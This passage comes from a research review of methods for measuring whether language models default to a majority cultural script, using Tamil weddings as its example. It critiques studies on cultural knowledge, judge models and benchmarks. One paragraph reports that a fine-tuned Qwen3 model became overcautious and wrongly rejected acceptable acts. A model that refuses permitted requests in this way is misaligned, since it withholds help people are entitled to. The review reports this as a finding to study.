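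To count clichés, coders mark each phrase that seems to be there to make the wedding look Tamil rather than to tell the reader what happens. The researcher then subtracts the average number in members' descriptions, since members mention jasmine too. Coders need to count across the whole description because one mention of jasmine is unremarkable, but six such phrases in 150 words read like a brochure. Judging statements one at a time could miss this buildup. Tonga and colleagues judged statements this way when they had native speakers check 30 statements about weddings and death for stereotypes in each country and language. The speakers flagged 20% of the Japanese-language statements about Japan and none of the statements about China.

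Mentioning a real custom, such as the Kashi Yatra, more often than members do can also be a sign of cliché, so coverage above the members' level isn't an improvement.

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far models rely on markers such as local names and objects. They distinguish templated localisation, which puts these markers into a stock story, from holistic localisation, which also changes the plot, setting and values. Five models each wrote five children's stories for every combination of 125 topics and 193 nationalities, a total of 120,625 stories per model.

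The researchers then removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality, a few at a time, until a trained classifier could no longer identify which country a story was for. Removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary was enough, depending on the model. The remaining text shared more word sequences across countries than the original stories did, which suggests that the models were filling in shared templates.

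This supports the idea that the local details in such stories are mostly superficial. The percentages are hard to interpret, though, because they refer to distinct words. Most distinct words in any large collection are rare, so the percentages don't show how much of a typical story is local. The study also didn't apply the method to stories by people, and human-written stories about honesty for children in 193 countries might also differ mainly in names, food and places. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, were far from the best now available.

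The same test would be quite easy to run for weddings. The researcher would blank out the Tamil words in the model's descriptions of Tamil weddings and the Punjabi words in its descriptions of Punjabi ones, do the same to members' descriptions, and compare how similar each pair is. If the model's two descriptions become nearly identical and the members' don't, the model is describing the same wedding twice with different vocabulary.

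### Why whole-text similarity is not enough

Comparing the texts directly by computer takes less time than coding them. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) uses this method for three Indian storytelling traditions. Its reference texts are English translations of 11 passages from the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle, 21 from classical Tamil Sangam poetry, and 10 from Bengali folk tales.

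Claude Sonnet and Gemini each answered three prompts per tradition three times, producing 54 texts. One prompt only named the tradition, another added details of plot or theme, and the third was in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Rathore scored how similar the texts were using their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Identical texts score 1.

The models' texts were closer to the right tradition than to the other two in every case. Similarity to the right tradition averaged 0.55 to 0.66, depending on model and tradition, compared with 0.41 to 0.56 for the others. But the models' texts for different traditions also resembled one another, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore interprets this as partial homogenisation, in which the models keep some of what is distinctive about each tradition but add a good deal that is common to all three.

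The first finding is encouraging, although shared names may explain part of it. As Rathore acknowledges, the Rajasthani prompts and references both contain words such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar", so a text that repeats them will look faithful whatever happens in the story.

The evidence for homogenisation is much weaker, because Rathore doesn't report how similar the three sets of authentic texts are to one another. If they also scored 0.6, the models' texts would be no more alike than the authentic ones.

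The method also raises the scores. Rathore averaged the nine embeddings for each model and tradition before comparing traditions, and averaging removes much of what is particular to each text. If two texts from the same tradition have a typical similarity of *a*, and two from different traditions *b*, the similarity between averages of *n* texts is

*b* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*]

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 and *n* = 9, this comes to 0.62, so texts from different traditions that score only 0.4 when compared one by one would produce a figure near the top of Rathore's range.

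Prompting in the regional language lowered similarity to the right tradition by 0.26 for Rajasthani, 0.11 for Tamil and 0.27 for Bengali. The drop could come entirely from the change of language, because the test compares Hindi, Tamil and Bengali texts with English references, using a program trained mostly on English. The models could also know the traditions better in English. Rathore names the language mismatch as one of the most important problems to fix. A fair test would use references in the original languages and a multilingual program.

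Even with those repairs, a similarity score could not replace the coding sheet. A single number cannot show whether a text left out the Kashi Yatra, added a sangeet or did both. The score is also likely to miss errors in order and roles. A description in which the bride ties the thali around the groom's neck has almost the same words as a correct one and would score almost the same, but any member of the community would notice the mistake at once.

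## Separating missing knowledge from knowledge left unused

A developer whose model keeps adding a sangeet to Tamil Brahmin weddings has to find out whether the model lacks the local knowledge or has it and doesn't use it. A model that lacks it needs more text about these weddings, while one that has it probably needs new example answers or a better prompt. Coverage and intrusion scores would look the same in both cases.

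Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make the same distinction for facts from Wikipedia. They argue that missing facts call for larger models or broader training data, while facts that a model has stored but can't recall call for changes after pretraining. The strongest models among the 13 they tested had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

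Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all of four other tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would be scored as having stored 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that some knowledge is present but hard to reach. Reasoning helped models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

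### The paired test

For each error in a description, the researcher writes a self-contained question and asks the same model in a new conversation. If the model described a Tamil Brahmin bride as wearing a red lehenga, the question might be "What does a Tamil Brahmin bride wear when the groom ties the thali?" A wrong answer means the model lacked the knowledge, and a right one means it had the knowledge but did not use it. Because answers vary, the researcher should ask several times. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question and required more than half to be correct.

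It helps to also ask about the elements the model got right. In an invented example, the local inventory has 40 elements, a model mentions 12 of them in its description, and each question has four options.

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the element | 11 | 1 |
| Leaves it out | 19 | 9 |

The wrong answer about an element the model did mention is worth checking, since the question may be badly worded. The bottom row seems to show 19 omissions that the model had the knowledge to avoid, but some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If the model knows *k* of the 28 omitted elements and guesses the rest, it should get

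*k* + (28 − *k*)/4

right. Setting this equal to 19 gives *k* = 16, so the model probably knew 16 and guessed three. Had the questions been true-false, 19 correct answers would imply that it knew only ten. Consensus analysis corrects for guessing in the same way. The correction gives a total without showing which answers were guesses, so open questions are better for sorting individual errors.

Members know nearly everything in the inventory and still leave out most of it, so a model's omission of elements it knows isn't enough to explain why it mentions fewer than they do. Suppose members know all 40 elements and mention 17 in a description of the same length, or about 43%. The model knows 28 and mentions 12 of them, also about 43%. Although 16 of the model's 28 omissions are elements it knows, it uses its knowledge as often as members use theirs. Its shortfall of five elements comes from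 the 12 it doesn't know.

This calculation treats all elements alike, although a gap in the model's knowledge about the thali matters more than one about a minor game. A better version weights each element by the share of members who mention it. The weights of the elements absent from the model's knowledge add up to the part of the shortfall due to missing knowledge, and the rest is due to unused knowledge.

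Intrusions are easier to interpret than omissions, because brevity can't explain them. If a model answers that a Tamil Brahmin groom doesn't arrive on a horse but then includes the horse when describing the wedding, the error clearly comes from unused knowledge, not missing knowledge.

### Turning errors in Indian stories into questions

Bhagat and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the errors that Indian readers found in stories. To identify the types of error, they first had nine people in three focus groups and another 15 in individual surveys read GPT-4 stories about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily life in their own regions. They then sorted the readers' objections into seven categories.

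| Category | Example from the stories |
| --- | --- |
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears an ornament reserved for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | Pupils in Rajasthan wear festival clothes to school |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" replaces the name of a particular dish |
| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
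| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character calls her aunt "Phuphaji", a title for an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in the place they knew. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the 540 stories and marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story. Six models wrote the stories in English and 13 Indian languages. They included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is now among the strongest models.

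Misrepresentations were 56% more frequent in stories in languages with a moderate amount of text available, such as Tamil and Hindi, than in English stories, and about four times as frequent in languages with less text. Linguistic errors accounted for much of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the languages with the least text, probably because those stories contained fewer customs, dishes and other local details to get wrong. The annotators marked only what was in the text, so the questions derived from their work test for wrong statements but not omissions.

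GPT-4.1 turned each marked passage and the annotator's comment into a question, and 61 people checked and corrected the results. This left 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of those in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the misrepresentations, and that the models probably fail to apply what they know when writing stories.

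### Does the evidence support that conclusion?

Guessing raises the scores only modestly. Of the English questions, 245 are multiple-choice or true-false. If the multiple-choice ones have three options each, a model guessing at random would get about 17% of all the English questions right. Correcting for this lowers the English average from 77% to about 72%, and a similar calculation lowers the Indian-language average from 60% to about 55%.

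Some questions also give away part of the answer. One asks which of three Odia dishes people don't typically serve at wedding feasts. The original story had put one of them, pakhala, on the menu. A model that is told one of the three doesn't belong could answer correctly by noticing that pakhala, which is fermented rice, is everyday food. Another question gives two sentences about kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, and asks which is a cliché. A model can pick "A complex kolam meant the woman was educated" from the wording alone. A correct answer to either question is weak evidence that the model knew enough to avoid the error.

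The averages across models create a different problem, because they mix one model's errors with other models' knowledge. Imagine that each of six models is ignorant of every fact behind its own errors but knows 92% of the facts behind everyone else's. If each contributes the same number of questions, average accuracy would be

5/6 × 0.92 ≈ 0.77

This matches the published English average, even though ignorance caused every error. To rule out ignorance as the cause, Bhagat and colleagues also scored each model on questions derived from its own stories.

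| Model | English, all questions / own errors | Indian languages, all questions / own errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% / 72.2% | 41.0% / 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72.2% / 71.2% | 57.6% / 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% / 74.1% | 58.1% / 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% / 75.7% | 62.1% / 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% / 86.7% | 66.1% / 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% / 78.0% | 74.1% / 72.2% |

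In English, every model could answer more than 70% of the questions about the facts behind its own errors. Even allowing for guesses and hints, this is good evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain most of those errors. The Indian-language results are much less clear. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4.1 appears to have learned only about half the facts behind its errors, and Aya a little over a quarter. Missing knowledge could therefore account for about half of GPT-4.1's errors and most of Aya's.

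A model might answer a question about a local custom incorrectly in Odia because its Odia is poor rather than because it doesn't know the custom. Asking the same question in English would help distinguish these two causes.

Gemini's results suggest that missing knowledge plays some part in English too. It answered 14% of all the English questions wrongly, but 22% of those from its own stories. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that questions derived from Gemini's and GPT-4.1's errors may be harder. All six models answered every question, so comparing their scores would test this explanation. If the other five also do worse on the questions from Gemini's stories, those questions are harder, but if only Gemini does, it probably lacked those facts.

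The answer key is also uncertain. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 82% of the time on whether the answer was right, and 69% of the time on whether the question had only one right answer. If a comment like the one rejecting the Kashi Yatra became a question, a model that called the rite a Tamil Brahmin custom would lose the point, even though its answer is true of many families. Such errors make scores underestimate models' knowledge.

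### Recognising an Igbo custom and explaining it

A request to describe a wedding is open-ended, unlike a multiple-choice question. The test by Uzor and colleagues uses both formats and shows how much the choice between them can matter. Its 296 questions cover Igbo kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. For 59 of them, a native-speaking linguist scored the eight models' open answers in English and Igbo.

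On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its open answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% on multiple choice and 26.0% on open answers. No other model got more than 4.5% of its open answers fully correct. Guessing explains very little of the gap, since correcting for it only lowers GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score to about 83%.

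The wrong options may explain more of the difference. One question is about a proverb on sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option says that people must divide resources strictly into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model can reject that without having seen the proverb, because the tone is wrong and it conflicts with almost any account of family life in an Igbo village. Four of the eight models also scored significantly lower when the researchers shuffled the options. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstates what a model knows about the custom, and overstates even more what it will use without being given options.

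Still, the gap doesn't measure unused knowledge. The open questions asked for an explanation of two to four sentences, which is harder than naming a custom, so a model could have learned what a five-part kola nut means and still explain it badly. The scores come from one linguist, who gave each of the 1,415 answers the same mark for accuracy as for cultural richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can't be rich, but that doesn't explain why no accurate answer was thin. It seems more likely that the linguist made a single judgement and entered it twice. Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the other seven models' answers. On a scale of 0 to 2, it gave those answers an average of 0.57 for accuracy, compared with the linguist's 0.05. Having a second native speaker score the answers would show how much of that difference comes from the linguist's strictness.

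Gemini 2.0 Flash's open answers are better evidence of unused knowledge. The linguist rated their average accuracy at 0.24 in English, 0.58 when only the question was in Igbo, and 0.78 when both the question and the instructions were in Igbo. If the model can explain a custom in Igbo, it has learned it, so at least some of its failures in English were failures to recall. No other model improved significantly in Igbo.

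The study also tried to test whether models distinguish two Igbo regions. Imo, whose dialect is close to standard Igbo, is well represented online, while Ebonyi has a less documented dialect. The models answered as five characters from each state, including a widow and a professor, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the states. Uzor and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions for this test, with the same correct option for both states, so a model with detailed regional knowledge could get the same score as one with none. Testing whether models distinguish Iyer and Iyengar weddings would require questions whose correct answers differ between the two communities, and open descriptions of both weddings.

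### Knowing a rule and breaking it

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers all four cells of the two-by-two table. Its dataset contains 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One set of questions asks directly whether something is acceptable, such as giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. The other contains ordinary-sounding requests in which the taboo is easy to overlook.

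In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised a taboo but still broke it in 68% of cases, recognised and respected it in 27%, and failed to recognise it in fewer than 5%. That puts recognition at over 95%, which is surprisingly high for a model that answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly. One possible explanation is that there were about 3.4 direct questions per taboo and a single correct answer counted as recognition. If so, a model answering yes or no by coin toss would be credited with recognising about 91% of the taboos.

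A safer estimate starts with how often the model says no when it shouldn't. It wrongly rejected 20% of acceptable acts. If it also says no 20% of the time when it doesn't know a taboo, the share it knows is about

(0.76 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.70

The model failed 71% of the indirect requests. Since it knew 70% of the taboos, it failed at least roughly 41% of the requests despite knowing the taboo involved (70 + 71 − 100). This figure is approximate because the number of questions per taboo varies, but the gap between what the model knew and what it used is still substantial. The gap may be smaller than this, because the judge also failed answers that avoided the offensive act without pointing out the taboo.

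He and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on indirect requests paired with suitable answers. Failures fell from 67.5% to 22.0%, but accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%, because the model had become overcautious. Mixing in questions from the World Values Survey prevented that drop while keeping most of the benefit. These results suggest that training may help models use knowledge they already have, but the training answers also stated the taboos, so the model may have learned new facts too. A developer who used this method to train a model to include the Kashi Yatra should check that it doesn't also add the rite to weddings in other Tamil castes.

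Models also fail to use what they can infer about the user. In Miao and colleagues' conversations, models identified the user's country about 80% of the time from a single indirect cue, and almost always with more cues. They chose appropriate measurement units much less often. Stating the user's background outright narrowed this gap for every model except Llama.

Clearer prompts don't supply missing knowledge, however. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on Korean questions about pictures. After the researchers rewrote vague questions to be explicit, errors due to missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0% of all errors. For example, models mistook orange bags beside a country road for safety markers or wasp traps, while Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for snow. The number of cultural errors may not have risen, since it would be about the same if rewriting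 eliminated a third of all errors.

### An experiment that could settle it for one model

None of these studies measures free recall, recognition and use on the same cultural items. Doing so for one model and one wedding would take little more than the material the researcher already has. For each element in the local inventory, there would be four measurements, each in new conversations:

- Use: does the model include the element when it describes the wedding?
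- Free recall: does it include the element when asked to list everything that happens, with the same instructions members received and the same follow-up, "What else?"
- Recognition: can it pick the element from options that include plausible customs from the north Indian wedding?
- Use after a reminder: does it include the element when the prompt supplies the local facts before asking for a description?

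The free list should be accompanied by an open question about each element, because even members forget to list things they know. The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. "Low" means clearly below the members' figure.

| Free recall | Recognition | Use | Use after a reminder | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | Normal | The model lacks the knowledge |
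| Low | High | Low | Normal | It has some knowledge but can't easily recall it |
| High | High | Low | Normal | It can recall the element but doesn't do so when writing |
| High | High | Low | Low | The default persists even with the facts in the prompt |

In the first case, the developer needs more text about the community or a way for the model to look up the facts. In the second and third, prompting or further training could help. The last case would be the strongest evidence of a default that knowledge alone can't correct.

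A model can copy facts from the reminder into its description, which would raise coverage whatever the reason for the earlier omissions. Intrusions are more informative than coverage. Suppose a sangeet appeared in 60 of the model's 100 descriptions and 30 of the members', and the reminder describes the Kashi Yatra, the swing and the thali but doesn't mention a sangeet. If the sangeet falls to about 30, the local facts were enough to displace the national script. If it stays near 60, the model has added the local facts to the script it was already using. A second version of the prompt should contain equally long but irrelevant facts, to show whether any extra text has the same effect.

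The facts must also be relevant to the request. In Arora and colleagues' test, supplying facts about each option barely changed the models' choices, but the prompt didn't say where the people lived. Adding examples may not be enough either. For *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and two other models write 93 stories in Urdu set in Pakistan. In one story, a rickshaw driver mentions a "gas station", although Pakistanis say "petrol pump". GPT-5.1 very probably knows the usual term, which a single direct question could check. Adding a few examples to the prompt left most of the cultural errors in place.

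Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at recalling a fact when the question reversed the order in which the source text presented it, but no worse at recognising the answer among options. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. An article on the Kashi Yatra might begin with the rite and then say that Tamil Brahmins perform it, whereas a description of a wedding has to go from the community to the rite. The researcher should therefore ask both "Which communities perform the Kashi Yatra?" and "What happens before a Tamil Brahmin couple exchange garlands?" A model that can answer only the first has learned the fact, but not in the direction it needs to describe the wedding.

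## How the measurements go wrong

A gap between a model's descriptions and those of community members may come from the model, or from how the researcher recruited informants, worded the questions or scored the answers. Some of these research errors make a model appear to default to the majority schema when it doesn't. Others hide a real default, and these are easier to miss because researchers have less reason to recheck a reassuring result.

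### Countries standing in for cultures

Many studies treat a country as a single culture. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for India. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life, such as what gift people usually give new parents. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they gave the same answer to only 52 of those, or 39%.

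The true figure may be somewhat higher than 39%, because the study counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. But some of the differences are clearly real. For harvest festival games, people in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, and people in Central India named kite flying. The study's much lower figure for festivals and rituals, 1.8%, isn't comparable with the 39%, because it seems to be 2 out of all 109 questions on the subject, including those on which some region had no agreed answer.

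Madhusudan and colleagues also had eight models choose among regional answers to 79 questions that didn't mention a region. Equal treatment would give each region about 20% of the choices. Central India got 25% to 29%, the North 22% to 26%, and the West 13% to 18%. This is good evidence of a national default, although marriage wasn't among the topics. Models picking the most widespread answer could explain part of the pattern, since the North and Central India agree with each other more than any other pair, but the West agrees with both almost as often and the models still chose it less than an equal share of the time.

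Researchers can detect this error by comparing agreement within and between regions, castes or religions, as with Iyers and Iyengars. They should then state which group each claim covers.

### Informants who are easy to reach

Madhusudan and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and warn that it favours English-speaking, well-connected Indians. These people have probably had more contact with the dominant script. If they are taken to represent a whole community, the human baseline moves towards that script and the model looks better than it should.

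Suppose 30 of 40 informants live in Chennai, and 15 of them mention a sangeet. Of the 10 who live in villages, only one does. The raw baseline is 16/40, or 40%. If half the community actually lives in villages, the weighted baseline is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

A model that mentions a sangeet in half its descriptions is 10 percentage points above the first baseline and 20 above the second. Weighting can't make up for a tiny sample, though. If one of 10 villagers mentions a sangeet, the share of all villagers who would mention one could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, so the researcher needs to recruit more villagers.

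Living abroad can change what informants report. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to write down social norms, and recruited some of them through a platform whose workers live in English-speaking countries. To bring the home culture to mind, they first showed each person five pictures of things like flags, festivals and historical sites. The pictures may have steered people towards famous symbols, which could be one reason the norms they wrote were more stereotypical than a model's.

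For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities through community networks. Participants had to have lived in the region and to use its language regularly. They judged AI-generated stories alone, then met to discuss the ones they had disagreed about. Such meetings can show whether someone missed a detail or whether families do things differently. But about four people per community is too few to estimate how common a custom is.

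### Questions that carry their source culture

BLEnD, which supplied DiSCo's questions, is a benchmark about everyday life in many countries. Uzor and colleagues point out that it includes the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar question about China. People don't celebrate Thanksgiving in either place. BLEnD's creators produced these questions by translating ones written for one country and replacing the country's name.

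Translating a question with a false premise back into English wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wording is correct. The mistake would show up in the answers as blanks, guesses and complaints, so informants need a way to reject a question. Less obvious false premises are more dangerous because people will try to answer. "What do the bride and groom promise each other?" could lead a Tamil informant to describe the seven steps as wedding vows, which would make the elicited schema look more like a white wedding. It is safer to have members of each community write their own questions and to translate in both directions.

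Naming the country in every question prevents a test from detecting which culture a model assumes by default. Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese undergraduates write questions as they would ask them at home, such as "Who was the first king?" The resulting test has 327 questions. The researchers compared it with 232 questions translated from BLEnD, and ran both sets with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

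| Model | Local questions, plain / with instruction | BLEnD questions, plain / with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% / 77.7% | 55.2% / 54.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% / 63.3% | 50.0% / 51.3% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% / 60.9% | 51.7% / 53.5% |

The instruction more than doubled Gemini's score on the local questions, so the model could answer many of them but didn't interpret them as being about Portugal by default. The instruction made almost no difference to scores on the BLEnD questions. Gervásio, a version of Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese, did better than Llama when neither had the instruction and slightly worse when both did, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the default more than it added knowledge.

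The absolute scores mean less because the guidelines encouraged students to choose questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, which lowers any model's score. Brazil also has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so it is reasonable for a model to treat a Portuguese speaker as Brazilian unless the wording is clearly European.

### Option order, wording and missing choices

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much survey-style measures of cultural alignment depend on format. They examined five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for stability (whether answers stay the same after trivial changes in format), extrapolability (whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others) and steerability.

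To test stability, researchers asked the models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the options, and switched between answers in numbers and answers in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore change a model's answer by more than countries typically differ.

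Khan and colleagues also had models choose between the two cover letters in each of 600 pairs, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons before rating, their average preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. This shift is large, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are arbitrary than a shift caused by reversing a list, because asking for reasons changes the task more.

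Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with four options, none of them neutral, and also found a ranking of countries. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced answers may still reflect a slight lean, but we can't tell from them whether it is slight or strong. A question that makes a model choose one country's breakfast has the same limitation.

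One study tested extrapolability by grouping 65 countries by six broad cultural dimensions, then checking whether one or two of those dimensions would reproduce the groups. The smaller sets did little better than chance, for people as well as for models. The models' result is hard to interpret because each model answered for only 13 of the countries. Still, the study gives good reason not to infer how a model describes Tamil funerals from how it describes Tamil weddings.

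In the steerability test, the models answered as people from the 15 countries. With one prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the distance between countries. With an optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. The 1.94 ratio is weaker evidence of poor steerability than it appears if, as seems likely, the human answers were national averages. Suppose individuals' answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their country's average, while the averages of two countries typically differ by 0.16. An ordinary citizen's answers would then also give a ratio of about 2. The 6.14 ratio is much harder to explain this way.

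Presenting the options in random order over many runs, as Madhusudan and colleagues did, stops the order from favouring one culture. It can also hide the effect of order on the model's choices, because a model that always picks the first option will choose every culture equally often and appear to have no default. Researchers should therefore also report how often the model makes the same choice when only the order changes.

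Blank answers need to be counted separately from wrong ones, because technical limits can also look like ignorance. In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B gave no answer to 11,826 of 19,536 multiple-choice prompts because its reasoning used up the space allowed. Uzor and colleagues couldn't repeat those prompts because the provider had since withdrawn the model from its shared service, so they counted them as wrong.

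### Writing norms and rating them

Liu and colleagues consider survey questions a poor guide to how models behave, so they used film plots instead. They gave people and GPT-4o the plots of 80 films from four countries and asked which social norms each story involved. A separate group of people from those countries then rated the norms.

The raters found GPT-4o's norms more generic and less stereotypical than the human ones, and about as accurate, though slightly less so for China. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate norms as a person from each country would. It predicted that Chinese people would mostly disagree that "It is bad to work all of the time", but actual Chinese raters moderately agreed. A researcher who only had the model write norms would conclude that it avoids stereotypes, while one who only had it rate them might conclude the opposite.

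This is evidence that format matters, but it isn't a direct comparison of surveys with stories, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask the model the standard survey questions. They also illustrate the hidden stereotypes with only four norms. For one of these, on marrying within one's own religion, GPT-4o predicted that Indians would agree, and they did, so a prediction that matches a stereotype can still be accurate.

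When no country was named, GPT-4o's ratings were closest to those it gave when answering as an American and furthest from those it gave when answering as a Chinese person. Like the everyday-norms study, this test compares the model's default answers with its own portrayal of each country.

### A judge that shares the default

Reading hundreds of descriptions is slow, so many researchers have another language model do it. If that model also treats a sangeet as a normal part of any Indian wedding, it won't mark one as an error where local weddings don't have one. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) warns that this makes the evaluation circular, since the judging model applies its own cultural frame to the answers it marks.

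*JuICE* (2026) measured how many errors judge models miss. The benchmark contains 1,050 long answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, with errors that native speakers confirmed. In one example, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. Some of the other passages it flagged may also have been errors, because the annotators didn't try to find every error.

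The judges were worst at noticing omissions. The six best found only 19% to 31% of the errors in which essential cultural context was missing. If a judge notices a quarter of the missing elements in both the model's and the members' descriptions, a true shortfall of 0.33 in the model's coverage would appear as about 0.08.

Giving one model judge definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its detection rate from 34% to 39%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. A checklist of expected elements should help more, because the judge then only has to check whether the Kashi Yatra, for example, is in the text, without having to know that it belongs there.

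A judge model can also be reliable for one community and unreliable for another. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, five judge models scored the stories from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated with those of Luo participants at 0.82 to 0.89, but no judge's scores correlated significantly with those of AmaXhosa participants. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. Ranking communities by the judges' scores alone could give a badly wrong order.

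The remedy is to have members score a sample without seeing the judge's labels, and to check the direction of the errors as well as the overall agreement. In *The Culture Within*, human annotators agreed with 86% of one judge's labels. They agreed with 96% of the labels that marked an answer as fitting a documented norm, but only about 76% of those that marked an answer as departing from it. As a result, the rate of departures was 51% by the judge's labels and 41% by the annotators'.

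Showing annotators a model's decisions first weakens their check of those decisions. Madhusudan and colleagues' annotators saw GPT-4o's decision beside the raw answers, and two of them agreed with each other in every case. They overruled GPT-4o fairly often, but their perfect agreement probably came partly from seeing the same decisions.

### When the intrusion is accurate

Comparing the model's description with those of community members allows for customs the community has borrowed, such as the sangeet, but only if the model and the members describe the same period.

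A recent change in a practice usually shows up as a difference between generations. Suppose 15% of informants over 60 and 55% of those under 40 mention a sangeet. With equal numbers in each group, the baseline is 35%. A model that mentions a sangeet in 60% of its descriptions is 25 points above the baseline but only 5 points above the younger group. If the prompt asks about weddings today, the younger group is the fairer comparison because they are more likely to be describing current weddings.

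People may also say that the sangeet is "not ours" even if they have danced at one. The researcher should ask separately whether the last wedding they attended had a sangeet and whether they consider the sangeet a custom of their community. A model that includes a sangeet in a Tamil wedding may be right about current practice and still be wrong to call it an ancient Tamil rite.

Asking about the last wedding has a bias of its own, because large weddings have more guests to report them. Imagine that half of all weddings have 500 guests and half have 100, and that 60% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones include a sangeet. The true share is 40%, but the share among guests' reports would be

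(500 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2)/600 ≈ 53%

Asking people about their own wedding or a sibling's reduces this bias.

### Can a list of elements represent a culture?

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 benchmarks and identifies four ways they frame culture: as knowledge, such as facts about holidays and food; as preference, meaning shared values and attitudes; as dynamics, or what people do and mean in a particular situation; and as bias, which covers stereotypes and discrimination. Most of the prominent benchmarks use the first two. The paper also describes six recurring faults and includes a table of which benchmarks have each one.

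| Fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform bias | Online sources over-represent Western, urban users | 20 |
| Nation as culture | National borders stand in for cultural ones | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's labels stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Rating scales replace judgements about situations | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the correct one | 6 |
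| Missing context | Questions omit history and setting | 4 |

These counts are a rough guide. The table has 21 rows rather than 20, and AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim they are representative. One of them, CoCo-LM, is a pretraining method, not a cultural benchmark. The table also doesn't mark NormAd as treating nations as cultures, although NormAd tests etiquette country by country.

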